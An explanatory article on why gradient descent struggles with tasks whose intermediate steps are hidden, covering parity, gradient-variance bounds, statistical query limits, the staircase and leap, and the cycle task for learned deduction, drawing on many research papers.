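# Why gradient descent struggles to learn logic and mathematics with hidden intermediate steps

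## What a hidden intermediate step is, and how gradient descent learns

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. It starts from a network whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) are random, measures how wrong the network's answers are, and changes every weight a little in the direction that most reduces the error. It repeats this, often millions of times. Some answers depend on a partial result, like the carry in an addition. When the training data contains only the question and the answer, that partial result is a hidden intermediate step. Gradient descent can fail to learn a chain of hidden steps even when each step is trivial and the network is easily big enough to do the computation.

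Deduction is the plainest case. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, use a list of priorities: task 4 has priority over task 1, and task 1 has priority over tasks 2, 3 and 5. Does task 4 have priority over task 2? Yes, by way of task 1, which the question never mentions. (Does task 3 have priority over task 5? The list doesn't settle it.)

Symbolic solving means satisfying a set of exact constraints, sometimes from raw input. In visual Sudoku, the puzzle is given as pictures of digits, and the hidden step is identifying the digit in each picture. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) describe in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* how one neural solver failed at visual Sudoku until researchers supplied labels for the individual pictures.

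Algorithms and arithmetic also have hidden intermediate steps. The sum 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000, but 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999. Changing the last digit of the input changes every digit of the result, through a series of carries that appear in neither the question nor the answer.

AI can do mathematics despite these limits. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model. A day later, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around the proof-checking language Lean certified all 17 million lines of it. In October OpenAI had published results on 372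 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had put to an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts that to very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, the small units of text that such a model reads and writes. These models write out their intermediate steps at enormous length, whereas the limits discussed here concern steps that training does not show.

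### Loss, gradient and network

Training needs a number that measures error, and that number is the loss. For an input x with correct answer y, a common choice is half the squared difference between the network's output f(x) and y:

loss = ½ (f(x) − y)²

The average of this over the data depends only on the weights, so every setting w of the weights has its own average loss F(w). The gradient ∇F(w) is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly and the others stayed put. One step of gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient,

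w(new) = w(old) − η ∇F(w(old)),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Averaging over the whole data set at every step is expensive. Practitioners therefore use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random sample. In the procedure that Wies and colleagues analyse, the sample is a single example.

Each step of gradient descent depends only on the slope at the current weights, so a far better setting elsewhere has no influence unless the slope happens to lead there. This method works only if the gradient contains useful information about the function the network is supposed to learn. It usually does, or deep learning would not work, but *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) examines tasks where it doesn't.

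A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. The network would have to compute any intermediate results in its middle layers, but ordinary training gives those layers no targets of their own. It adjusts their weights only according to how they affect the final output.

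The transformer, the design behind current language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or single bits. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives the standard definition. The network first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that also encodes the token's position. In the attention part of each layer, every position scores the positions it has access to, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of their vectors. A small feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. The number of layers is fixed, so a transformer that has to answer at once has the same number of rounds to combine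 information however long the chain of steps in the problem is.

### Training on answers and training on steps

End-to-end training uses only inputs and final answers, while step supervision adds the correct intermediate results as targets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a task in which the two methods differ only in the loss. Each input is a set of k small images, each containing one straight line that slopes up or down. The answer is whether the number of downward lines is odd or even. One network gives each image a score, and a second network combines the k scores into an answer.

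In the end-to-end version, the loss depends only on the final odd-or-even answer. The version with step supervision adds a loss that compares each image's score with the true slope of its line. End-to-end training was much slower, and once k was large enough, it made no progress, even though it ran for 20,000 steps of SGD and the version with step supervision ran for only 2,500.

An image network can recognise which way a line slopes without much difficulty. The hard part is the rule that combines the slopes. This rule is a parity, which is whether the number of ones among some bits is odd or even. Parity is the standard test case in this field, and it is small enough to work through by hand.

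### The parity of four bits

It helps to write a one as −1 and a zero as +1, because multiplication then does the counting. The product of the bits is +1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. For four bits the answer is x1·x2·x3·x4, and a running product gets there one bit at a time. Here are the steps for the bits 1, 0, 1, 1:

| Step | New bit | Running product | Ones so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
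| y1 = x1 | −1 | −1 | 1, odd |
| y2 = y1·x2 | +1 | −1 | 1, odd |
| y3 = y2·x3 | −1 | +1 | 2, even |
| y4 = y3·x4 | −1 | −1 | 3, odd |

Every step after the first has two inputs, the current sign and a new bit, so there are four possible cases. The sign stays the same if the new bit is +1 and flips if it is −1. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes this procedure as a machine with two states, and shows that a one-layer transformer trained on a simpler task can carry it out when applied repeatedly, one step at a time.

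If y1, y2 and y3 are hidden, the training data contain only the four bits and y4. Of the sixteen possible inputs, eight are even and eight are odd. If the first three bits are 1, 0, 1, the input is either 1010, which is even, or 1011, which is odd. Whichever three bits are known, and whatever their values, the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and determines the answer, so knowing three bits doesn't help predict y4.

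Partial progress does not lower the loss either, which is a bigger problem for gradient descent. Suppose a network computes y3 perfectly and lacks only the last multiplication, y4 = y3·x4. Since x4 is + or − with equal probability, y3 matches the correct answer half the time, so a network that outputs y3 scores the same as one that guesses. Each correct step would lower the loss if y2 and y3 were training targets, but with y4 as the only target, the loss does not fall until the network combines all four bits.

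With a majority vote, by contrast, each bit on its own helps predict the answer. Suppose there is a fifth bit, so that there can be no tie, and the answer y is whichever sign occurs more often. If you know only the first bit and guess that the majority matches it, you are right whenever at least two of the other four bits also match it. This happens in 11 of their 16 combinations, or about 69% of the time. The same odds hold for each of the other bits.

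The gradient contains those hints. Take the simplest possible predictor, f(x) = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn, with the squared loss from above and uniformly random bits. The slope of the average loss with respect to the weight wi works out to

wi − (average of y·xi).

For majority, that average is 11/16 − 5/16 = 3/8 for every bit. Starting from zero, gradient descent increases all five weights equally, and a sum of the bits with equal positive weights always has the same sign as the majority. For parity, the average is 0 for every bit, so the labels contribute nothing to the slope. The slope is just wi, and gradient descent shrinks each weight to zero, leaving a predictor that gives the same output for every input. This predictor couldn't represent parity with any weights. A larger network also responds to combinations of bits, which may or may not be enough for it to learn parity. A transformer can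 solve majority in much the same way as the simple predictor. Kozachinskiy and colleagues note that one layer is enough, because attention with equal weights averages the bits and the network only has to compare the average with one half.

With only four bits, a network can train on all sixteen cases and memorize them. Networks can also learn somewhat larger parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), networks with ordinary training learned the parity of k bits hidden among n. The number of steps grew roughly like n to a power proportional to k, so training takes far longer as k increases. The error typically stayed flat for a long time and then dropped quickly. In an experiment in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), a network had to tell whether pictures of a 13-by-13 grid had an odd or even number of black dots. It fitted its training pictures but did no better than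 random guessing on new ones.

### Whether a solution exists, and whether training finds it

Kozachinskiy and colleagues list three reasons why a training run may never reach a decent accuracy. The model may be too big and overfit its data, the loss may be so rugged a function of the weights that gradient descent can't find the minimum, or there may be no setting of the weights that computes the target. Expressivity refers to whether such a setting exists, and learnability refers to whether training finds one. A network can be expressive enough to compute the target and still fail to learn it.

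Parity does this. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer can compute parity at every input length, then describe weights that let a four-layer transformer do so with ordinary softmax attention and no unusual components. Earlier constructions needed only two layers but relied on features that are impractical in a network meant to be trained.

Ordinary feed-forward networks show the same gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues picked a random subset of the d input bits and trained a network to output the parity of that subset. The network's single hidden layer had 10d units, enough to represent the parity of any subset. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d grew, and with only about 30 input bits, the network did no better than chance in any reasonable time.

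The data also contain the necessary information. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) points out that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, recovers the hidden subset from a number of examples proportional to d, in a number of steps proportional to d³. Gaussian elimination combines individual examples, whereas the gradient method in that analysis only has access to an average over them.

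More recent work on transformers points the same way. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the results of actual training runs. When a theory classed a task as hard, it was usually right. When a theory classed a task as easy, it was much less reliable, and the reason is the one above: an "easy" verdict tends to rest on weights that somebody constructed by hand, with no guarantee that training can find them. Their small transformers learned majority. On parity they failed to fit even the training data, which suggests a problem with the optimisation and not with the size or design of the network. (The network in the dots experiment did fit its training pictures, but the whole data set there was 1,000 images, few enough to memorise.)

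Training may miss a solution that exists partly because the weight settings that implement it are rare. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the settings that compute parity at every input length take up zero volume in the space of all possible transformer weights, so a random starting point will almost surely not be one of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the theorem also applies to the function that returns the first bit, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem is also about random weights and very long inputs, so it doesn't directly cover a trained network at practical lengths. The paper's experiments did test trained transformers, which computed majority correctly but failed on parity.

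The gap between expressivity and learnability is wider for harder tasks. Abbe and colleagues observe that a transformer whose depth may grow polynomially with the input can compute anything an ordinary computer can in polynomial time, including long chains of deduction. A proof that some transformer could solve a task is therefore very little evidence that training will produce one that does. Whether training succeeds depends on how much the gradient changes when the target changes.

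## When the gradient says nothing about the target

Suppose the target could be any function in some family. At a given setting of the network's weights, each candidate would label the data differently and so produce its own gradient. If these gradients differ a lot, a step of gradient descent moves the network towards the right candidate. If they are almost identical, the step is almost the same whichever function produced the labels, so training can't distinguish the candidates.

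Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this into a number. Write H for the family, |H| for how many functions it has, and F_h(w) for the average loss at weights w when the function h supplies the labels. The variance of the gradient across targets is

Var = average over h in H of ‖∇F_h(w) − m(w)‖²,

where m(w) is the mean gradient over the whole family. This is not the noise that SGD introduces by sampling. The gradients here are exact, and only the target changes.

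Their theorem applies when the candidates are mutually uncorrelated, which means that for any two of them the product h(x)·h′(x) averages zero over the inputs. Let G(w)² be an upper limit on the average squared length of the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. (G is large if small changes in the weights move the output a lot.) For targets with values +1 and −1, and for the squared loss or the usual classification losses,

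Var ≤ G(w)² / |H|.

### Why the bound holds

With the squared loss the proof takes a few lines. Write p(x) for the network's output and g(x) for its vector of derivatives, with one entry g_j(x) per weight. By the chain rule,

∇F_h(w) = average of (p − h)·g = average of p·g − average of h·g.

The first term is the same for every target, so anything the gradient reveals about h is in the second. (The linear predictor worked out earlier is an instance: there g_i is just x_i, and the second term is the average of y·x_i.)

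We can treat functions as vectors, with the average of a product as their dot product. Uncorrelated functions are then perpendicular, and the average of h·g_j is the length of g_j's projection onto h. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the projections onto perpendicular directions add up to at most the squared length of g_j, which is the average of g_j². The average squared projection over the |H| directions is therefore at most the average of g_j² divided by |H|. Summing over all the weights gives a bound of G²/|H|. This bounds the average squared distance of the gradients from the first term, and their average squared distance from their mean m(w) is never larger.

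The depth, width and design of the network affect the argument only through G. A bigger network may well have a larger G, but the sampling noise in its gradient grows with G.

Parities meet the condition exactly. When the parity of one set of bits is multiplied by the parity of another, each bit the sets share appears squared, so it equals 1 and drops out. For example, x1·x2 times x2·x3 is x1·x3, which is +1 as often as −1. At least one bit always remains in the product of two different parities, so the product is also +1 as often as −1 and the parities are uncorrelated. There are 2^d subsets of d bits, so |H| = 2^d and the standard deviation of the gradient across targets is at most G/2^(d/2).

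At d = 30 this standard deviation is about 0.00003 G. A computer can represent a difference that small, but sampling noise hides it. A gradient averaged over B examples has a random error of roughly G/√B, so each step would need about 2^30 examples, or a billion, to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. At d = 100 the standard deviation is at most 2^−50 G. Single-precision arithmetic rounds at about 2^−24 of a number's size, so the signal would be lost to rounding even with unlimited data. The parity experiment described earlier stalled at around d = 30.

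The bound holds at every setting of the weights, so it limits later steps as much as the first. Suppose d = 100 and the computer can't register a change smaller than a ten-millionth of G. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, the gradient differs noticeably from m(w) for at most one parity in about 10^16. For all the others, the network takes the same step whichever parity is the target and reaches the same new weights, where the bound applies again. It would take something like 10^16 steps before a sizeable share of the parities had affected the run. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a formal proof by Shamir that the number of steps must grow exponentially with d.

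### One fixed target

All this applies to a target drawn at random from a family, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that the difficulty comes from the random choice. If the subset is fixed and known in advance, people can choose a network that suits it. For example, an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits.

For an ordinary network, though, a single fixed parity can be as hard to learn as a random one. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove this in *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) using a symmetry. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer receives every input, and the usual starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, so nothing distinguishes one input position from another. If training could learn the parity of the first 15 bits out of 30, it could therefore learn the parity of any of the 155,117,520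 sets of 15 bits equally well.

The symmetry also shows where the difficulty stops. There is only one parity of all 30 bits, and there are only 30 parities of 29 bits, so these families are too small for the bound to rule out learning them. Doing at least slightly better than chance on a function is called weak learning. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that fully connected networks with symmetric random starting weights, trained by slightly noisy gradient descent, can efficiently weakly learn a function if and only if it has a noticeable correlation with a parity of very few bits or of nearly all of them. Two layers are enough to weakly learn every such function, and extra depth doesn't add any others.

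### Three pictures are too many

In the task with k pictures of sloping lines, an image network feeds into the parity computation. End-to-end training succeeded with one or two pictures but failed completely with three, whereas step supervision worked for every k tested.

Seeing three slopes is no harder than seeing two, so the trouble must be in what reaches the image network through the parity. A simplified calculation shows how much gets through. Let y_j be the true slope of line j, as +1 or −1, and s_j the network's score for it. Assume, generously, that the second network already multiplies the scores correctly, and take the loss −y·s1·s2·…·sk, where y = y1·y2·…·yk is the answer. Its derivative with respect to the first score is

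−y·s2·…·sk = −y1·(y2·s2)·…·(yk·sk).

The factor y1 is exactly the right correction for the first score. But each bracket averages only to ρ, the correlation between score and slope, which is close to zero before training. With k pictures, the useful part of the derivative is therefore ρ^(k−1) times the full correction. If ρ is 0.05, the image network gets the full correction for one picture, 5% of it for two and 0.25% for three, while the random noise stays just as large. Step supervision gives each score its own target, so every picture gets the full correction, as when k = 1.

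Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a bound with the same shape for an idealised version of the task, in which each "picture" is a list of d random numbers and its label depends on which side of an unknown plane it falls:

Var ≤ G(w)² · O(√(k·log d / d))^k.

The real pictures have 784 pixels. If we ignore the unspecified constant, the expression is about 0.09 for one picture, 0.017 for two and 0.004 for three.

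They also measured the signal in the last layer of the actual image network before training. The signal is the squared length of the average, over examples, of the answer times the derivative vector, and the noise is how much that product varies from one example to the next. In end-to-end training, the signal-to-noise ratio was so small from k = 3 onward that sampling noise and rounding could mask the signal completely. Training also stopped working at k = 3.

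### The older explanation: local minima

An earlier explanation for failures like this was that training gets stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights where every small change makes the loss worse even though much better settings exist elsewhere. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) built a task to study this problem. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels and contains three small shapes (pentominoes), each rotated by some multiple of 90 degrees and possibly doubled in size. The task is to determine whether all three are the same shape.

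Their network had two parts. The first looked at each of the 64 patches of the picture separately, and the second combined the results. They trained it with "hints", meaning the correct shape for every patch as an additional target, and without. The test errors were:

| Training pictures | With hints | Same design, no hints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
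| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

Nearest neighbours, decision trees and a plain convolutional network all stayed near 50%, which is chance. Gülçehre and Bengio attributed the difficulty to the composition of two highly nonlinear tasks, and described the network as stuck in an "effective local minimum". They used this term for any point where training stalls, either because it is a true minimum or because the algorithm can't find a way down in reasonable time. They also acknowledged newer work suggesting that true local minima are usually not the cause.

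The results suggest more than one problem. Without hints, the two-part network made no errors on its training pictures, so at those sizes it was memorising. To separate memorising from difficulty with optimisation, Gülçehre and Bengio also trained on an endless stream of new pictures, where memorising doesn't help. One version still had 50.1% error after 1.58 million pictures. Another, which rescaled the outputs of the first part to a standard range, got down to 27.5%. So there was also an optimisation problem, which a fairly simple change to the network reduced.

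Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the task with 100% accuracy and no hints. They trained a small fully connected network on about 486,000 pictures, using common improvements such as the Adam optimiser and batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside the network during training). Even their reconstruction of the original plain network began to make progress after more than 1,000 passes through the data.

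The gradient can explain the contrast with the sloping lines. If two of the three shapes match, "all the same" becomes more likely, so a pair of shapes gives some information about the answer, whereas two of three slopes give none about a parity. Ramapuram and Webb's replacement task is closer to parity: a picture counts as true if every type of symbol in it occurs an even number of times. With eight symbols of up to four types and 100 million training pictures, a standard image network with 34 layers averaged 79% accuracy. A network they designed to add up local features over the whole picture reached 100%, but nothing they tried fully solved the version with 14 symbols and seven types.

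*Knowledge Matters* is good evidence that hints help, but weak evidence that end-to-end training must fail without them. The variance theorem is much stronger where it applies, because it holds for any choice of network.

### Learning from averages

The theorem draws on statistical query learning, an older theory introduced by the computer scientist Michael Kearns. A statistical query algorithm picks a function of the input and the label (say, whether the third bit agrees with the label) and receives the average of that function over all the data, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. A gradient is a list of such averages, so whatever is hard for every statistical query algorithm is also hard for gradient descent with slightly imprecise gradients.

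The shadow argument limits how many parities one query can check. The squared correlations of a query with all the parities add up to at most 1, so its correlation can exceed the tolerance τ for at most 1/τ² of them. If the target is any of the other parities, the reply can be the same, so a query with a tolerance of 0.1 checks at most 100 candidates.

A sparse parity is the parity of k bits hidden among n, and the number of candidate targets grows roughly as n^k. Fifty bits have 19,600 subsets of three and 10,272,278,170 subsets of ten. If each query checks a hundred candidates, checking them all takes 196 queries for subsets of three and about 100 million for subsets of ten.

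Singling out one of ten billion subsets takes only about 33 bits of information, and each label supplies up to one bit, so a few dozen examples are normally enough to determine the answer. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from a shortage of data. A learner that receives only imprecise averages still has to find the answer by elimination.

### Progress that the loss does not show

On small problems, SGD comes fairly close to this limit. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* tested 15 network configurations on the parities of two, three and four bits among 10, 20 or 30, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. Each configuration solved each problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs at some learning rate. A transformer, which was not one of the 15, managed this only with batches of at least 16 examples. The number of steps followed the power of n described earlier, but grew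 more steeply for larger n.

The experiments are evidence against the idea that the long plateau in the error and the sudden drop at its end come from a random search that eventually gets lucky. Out of a million runs, none succeeded unusually early, as some random searches would have. Runs from the same starting weights took about the same time even when they saw different data. Making the network wider, which gives a random search more chances at once, stopped helping beyond a certain width.

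The gradient favours the k bits in the hidden subset from the beginning, but only by a very small margin. The paper shows this for a single unit that adds up all n inputs with equal weights and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The slope for each weight is a correlation between a majority vote and a parity, which covers the other k − 1 bits in the subset if the weight's own bit is inside it, and k + 1 bits if it is outside. Majority has a slightly stronger correlation with the smaller parity, so the relevant weights get a slightly larger push. The difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. With n around 50, that is about 125,000 examples for k = 4 and 2 × 10^15 for k = 10.

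A second model in the paper explains the long flat stretch. Its network multiplies k separate weighted sums, and each sum contains exactly one of the relevant bits. As with the sloping lines, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. For k = 3, with all weights starting at 1, the growth rate is w², so that

w(t) = 1/(1 − t).

The weight w doubles by t = 0.5 and reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. Suppose each sum also contains 99 irrelevant bits, whose weights stay at 1. Together they add noise of about √99, or roughly 10, which masks the relevant bit until w is also about 10. The error therefore stays close to 50% for about nine tenths of the training time, even though w moves in the right direction throughout. In the experiments with real networks, a measure of how far the weights had moved also rose steadily during the plateau.

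This doesn't contradict the variance theorem. For a family of 19,600 parities, the theorem allows a standard deviation of up to G/140, which is small but usable. For parities of ten bits out of 50, the limit is about G/100,000.

### What a single example adds

Every limit so far applies to learners that use inexact averages or gradients. Gaussian elimination avoids these limits because it combines individual examples, but it fails when even a small share of the labels are wrong. Researchers believe that with such noise, any algorithm needs around n^k steps to find a sparse parity, and several cryptographic schemes rely on this kind of problem being hard.

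When SGD uses one example per step, its gradient depends on the bits and label of that example rather than on an average over many, so a suitably built network can copy the example into its weights and compute with it later. *On the universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that if some algorithm can solve a learning problem efficiently, this form of SGD can too, on a network of reasonable size whose starting weights do not depend on the target. The result covers parity and still holds when there are small random errors in the weights at every step.

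This kind of network learns worse when its gradients are more precise. With exact gradients, or gradients averaged over large enough batches, information about individual examples is lost, so the statistical query limits apply again.

The network in the proof is very different from one that people would train. Its starting weights set up the equivalent of a memory and a processor, and SGD in effect runs an ordinary learning program on them. Abbe and Sandon say that there may be no practical reason to do this. But their theorem shows that any proof that "deep learning cannot learn parity" needs an assumption about the network, the starting weights or the precision of the gradient.

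Abbe and Boix-Adserà consider the sum of d inputs, each +1 or −1, modulo 8, with some random noise added to the labels. The sum includes every input, so there is no secret subset to find. They show that a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights, trained by SGD on one example at a time, still can't learn this function in polynomial time, provided that noisy parity is as hard as cryptographers assume. The reason is again a symmetry. Flipping the sign of an input makes no difference to how such a network trains, so a network that could learn the plain sum could also learn the sum with an unknown pattern of plus and minus signs, and that would solve noisy parity.

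Remainders are periodic because they repeat as the sum grows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues quote a related theorem by Shamir for targets that apply a periodic function to a hidden weighted sum of smoothly distributed inputs. For these targets, the variance of the gradient shrinks exponentially with both the number of inputs and the size of the hidden weights. Larger weights make the target oscillate faster.

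### When hidden steps leave a trace

Parity on uniformly random bits is an extreme case because no partial result correlates with the answer. In most computations, some partial results do. For example, if y is "a and b", knowing that a is true makes y more likely.

*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) shows that whether gradient training works can depend on correlations between intermediate values and the final answer. The circuits it studies are trees in which each gate combines two values into one, and a network of the same shape is trained layer by layer, starting at the inputs. Suppose the output of every gate that matters predicts the final answer slightly better than always guessing the more common answer. Of the gate's four possible input patterns, the loss then pushes those that produce a 1 in one direction and those that produce a 0 in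 the other. This teaches the network the gate, and the next layer can build on it. If a gate that matters has no correlation with the answer, all four patterns get the same push and the method fails.

Their demonstration uses the parity of 5 bits among 128. With uniformly random bits, training fails completely. If each bit is +1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the same network reaches a perfect solution. The signal that makes this possible is tiny. Each bit now averages 0.2, so the product of one relevant bit and the answer, which equals the product of the other four bits, averages 0.2^4 = 0.0016. Later steps are easier to detect because the product of three relevant bits and the answer averages 0.2^2 = 0.04.

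For circuits made of "and", "or" and their negations, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz construct input distributions where every gate's correlation with the answer is more than (2/3)^depth. For a tree ten layers deep, with 1,024 inputs, that lower bound is about 0.017. The correlations get weaker with every layer, but a reasonable amount of data is enough to detect them. These distributions are artificial, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz did only a quick check on natural data. In that check, even a tiny fragment of a photograph had some correlation with its label. A network that saw a single patch of 3 by 3 pixels from each photograph had the correct label among its top five guesses 2.6% of the time, against 0.5% for random guessing.

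A hidden step can also show up in the gradient if the target contains it. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) compares the parity x1·x2·…·x10 with the "staircase"

x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 + … + x1·x2·…·x10.

The terms of the staircase are the running products from the worked example of parity, so this target is the sum of all the intermediate results. With 30 input bits, the same five-layer network learned the staircase almost perfectly but learned nothing about the ten-bit parity by itself. It learned the staircase's terms in order, starting with x1. Once the network has learned x1, it needs to find only one more bit to learn x1·x2, and the same is true of each later term. The last term is the ten-bit parity that the network couldn't learn alone.

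*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) defines the leap of a function as the largest number of new bits that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The full staircase has leap 1, and a single product of four bits has leap 4. In x1 + x1·x2·x3 + x2·x3·x4·x5·x6·x7, which skips some steps of the staircase, the second term adds two bits and the third adds four, so the leap is 4.

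They conjecture that, for nearly all functions that depend on a few of d inputs, an ordinary network needs about d^(leap−1) steps of SGD, and never fewer than about d. With 100 inputs, a four-bit staircase would take about a hundred steps and the four-bit product alone about a million, up to constant and logarithmic factors. They prove a version of this only for a class of functions with Gaussian inputs, two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD, but their experiments fit the general conjecture. On a target with terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, the error fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new term. The length of each plateau matched the number of bits the term added.

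Each plateau is a saddle, where the loss is almost flat but some direction still lowers it. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the theory of this stepwise learning to a general class of networks, including some with attention.

The leap also lets us estimate how much a missing intermediate result slows learning. Learning the product of 2k bits takes about d^(2k−1) steps. Adding the product of the first k bits to the target reduces this to about d^(k−1). For eight bits among 100, the number of steps falls from 10^14 to a million.

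## Learned logical deduction: long chains and statistical shortcuts

Rules of the form "if a, then b" make up a graph, with an arrow from a to b for each rule. Whether c follows from a depends on whether a path of arrows leads from a to c, and the nodes along the path are the hidden intermediate steps. Training a network to answer such questions can fail in two ways. If no small part of the input gives any information about the answer, training makes no progress, as with parity. If small parts do give some information, training progresses quickly, but the network often relies on that information and never learns to follow the path.

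### One ring or two

Abbe and colleagues designed a problem without any such clues, called the cycle task. The input is a scrambled list of 2n arrows and the names of two nodes. Half the time, the arrows form one ring of 2n nodes, with the two named nodes directly opposite each other. Otherwise, they form two separate rings of n nodes, with one named node in each. The network has to determine whether a path connects the named nodes. Every node has exactly one arrow coming in and one going out, so counting arrows doesn't help.

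With n = 3, the single ring might be

A → B → C → D → E → F → A

with A and D as the named nodes. Pair each arrow with the one opposite it: A→B with D→E, B→C with E→F, and C→D with F→A. If the two arrows in any pair swap their targets, the ring splits in two, with A and D in different rings. Swapping in the first pair, for example, gives A→E→F→A and D→B→C→D.

A learner that reads only two of the six arrows leaves at least one pair unread, and a swap in that pair would change the correct answer but nothing the learner has read. For larger rings there are n pairs, so reading n − 1 arrows always leaves at least one pair unread. Because the node names are random, any n − 1 arrows have exactly the same distribution whether there is one ring or two.

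Even n arrows rarely help, because they can carry information only if they include one from every pair. A learner that hasn't followed the path can't tell which sets of arrows do. For n = 12, only 4,096 of the 2,704,156 possible sets of twelve arrows (0.15%) qualify.

Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this task, using 512 new examples per step. At all three sizes, the number of steps needed to reach 95% accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n. The smallest model failed from n = 7 onward, where the rings have 7 or 14 nodes, even after 100,000 steps (51 million examples). When the training data mixed all sizes from 2 to 7, it learned the sizes in order and began to beat chance at n = 7 within 30,000 steps.

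### Globality degree

To describe this kind of difficulty in general, Abbe and colleagues define the globality degree of a task. This is the smallest number k for which some set S of k input positions satisfies

I(X[S], P̂; Y) ≥ n^(−c) for some constant c.

X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P̂ for the number of times each token occurs in the whole input, and Y for the answer. The mutual information I measures how much the first two reveal about the third. It is zero if they reveal nothing, and at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer. The threshold n^(−c) is very low, because the information may shrink as the input length n grows, though no faster than some fixed power of n.

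The parity of k bits hidden among n has globality degree k, as long as k is at most half of n. The cycle task has degree at least n, because fewer than n tokens come from at most n − 1 arrows. By contrast, deciding whether two nodes in a random graph are connected has a low degree, because a node with many arrows is more likely to be connected to any other node.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. The conjecture covers transformers of reasonable size that start with random weights and in which every position can attend to every other. It also assumes that no single input is so common that memorising it would help.

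They prove the negative half of this for a variant of the cycle task, which has either one ring of 3n nodes or three rings of n. The nodes are in n levels of three. Three arrows lead from each level to the next, and from the last level back to the first. Since the names within each level are random, the arrows between consecutive levels can be arranged in any of six ways. Following the arrows once through all the levels from a node in the first level leads back to the same node if there are three rings, and to a different node in that level if there is one.

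Suppose a learner knows the arrangement at every level but one. Three equally likely possibilities remain for the missing level. One makes three rings, and the other two each make one ring. The task already generates one ring with probability 2/3, so knowing all the other levels gives no information about the number of rings. The missing level plays the same role as the missing bit in a parity.

The proof uses symmetry to turn this task into a large family of almost uncorrelated tasks. The gradient is then nearly the same for all of them, as in the variance theorem for parities. The result assumes gradients averaged over the whole distribution and slightly imprecise arithmetic, so it doesn't rule out that SGD on single examples could learn the task. It still holds if the network can write extra tokens before answering, as long as training sets no targets for them. If the correct steps are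 used as targets, each step depends on only a few tokens, so the degree is low. The paper has a conjecture and experiments for the original cycle task, but no proof.

The positive half of the conjecture has weaker support. The parity of all n bits has a very low globality degree, because the number of ones determines the answer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) lists this as a case where its theory and the conjecture diverge. Abbe and colleagues expect that a suitable transformer could learn this parity by averaging all the bits and memorising the right answer for each of the n + 1 possible averages.

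The small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained failed at this even for 8 bits, which allow only 256 different inputs. They got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their training examples right. This shows that a low globality degree does not guarantee success with the kind of transformer that people normally use for language. The result is not a strict counterexample, because each position in those transformers could attend only to earlier positions.

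### Clues in random graphs

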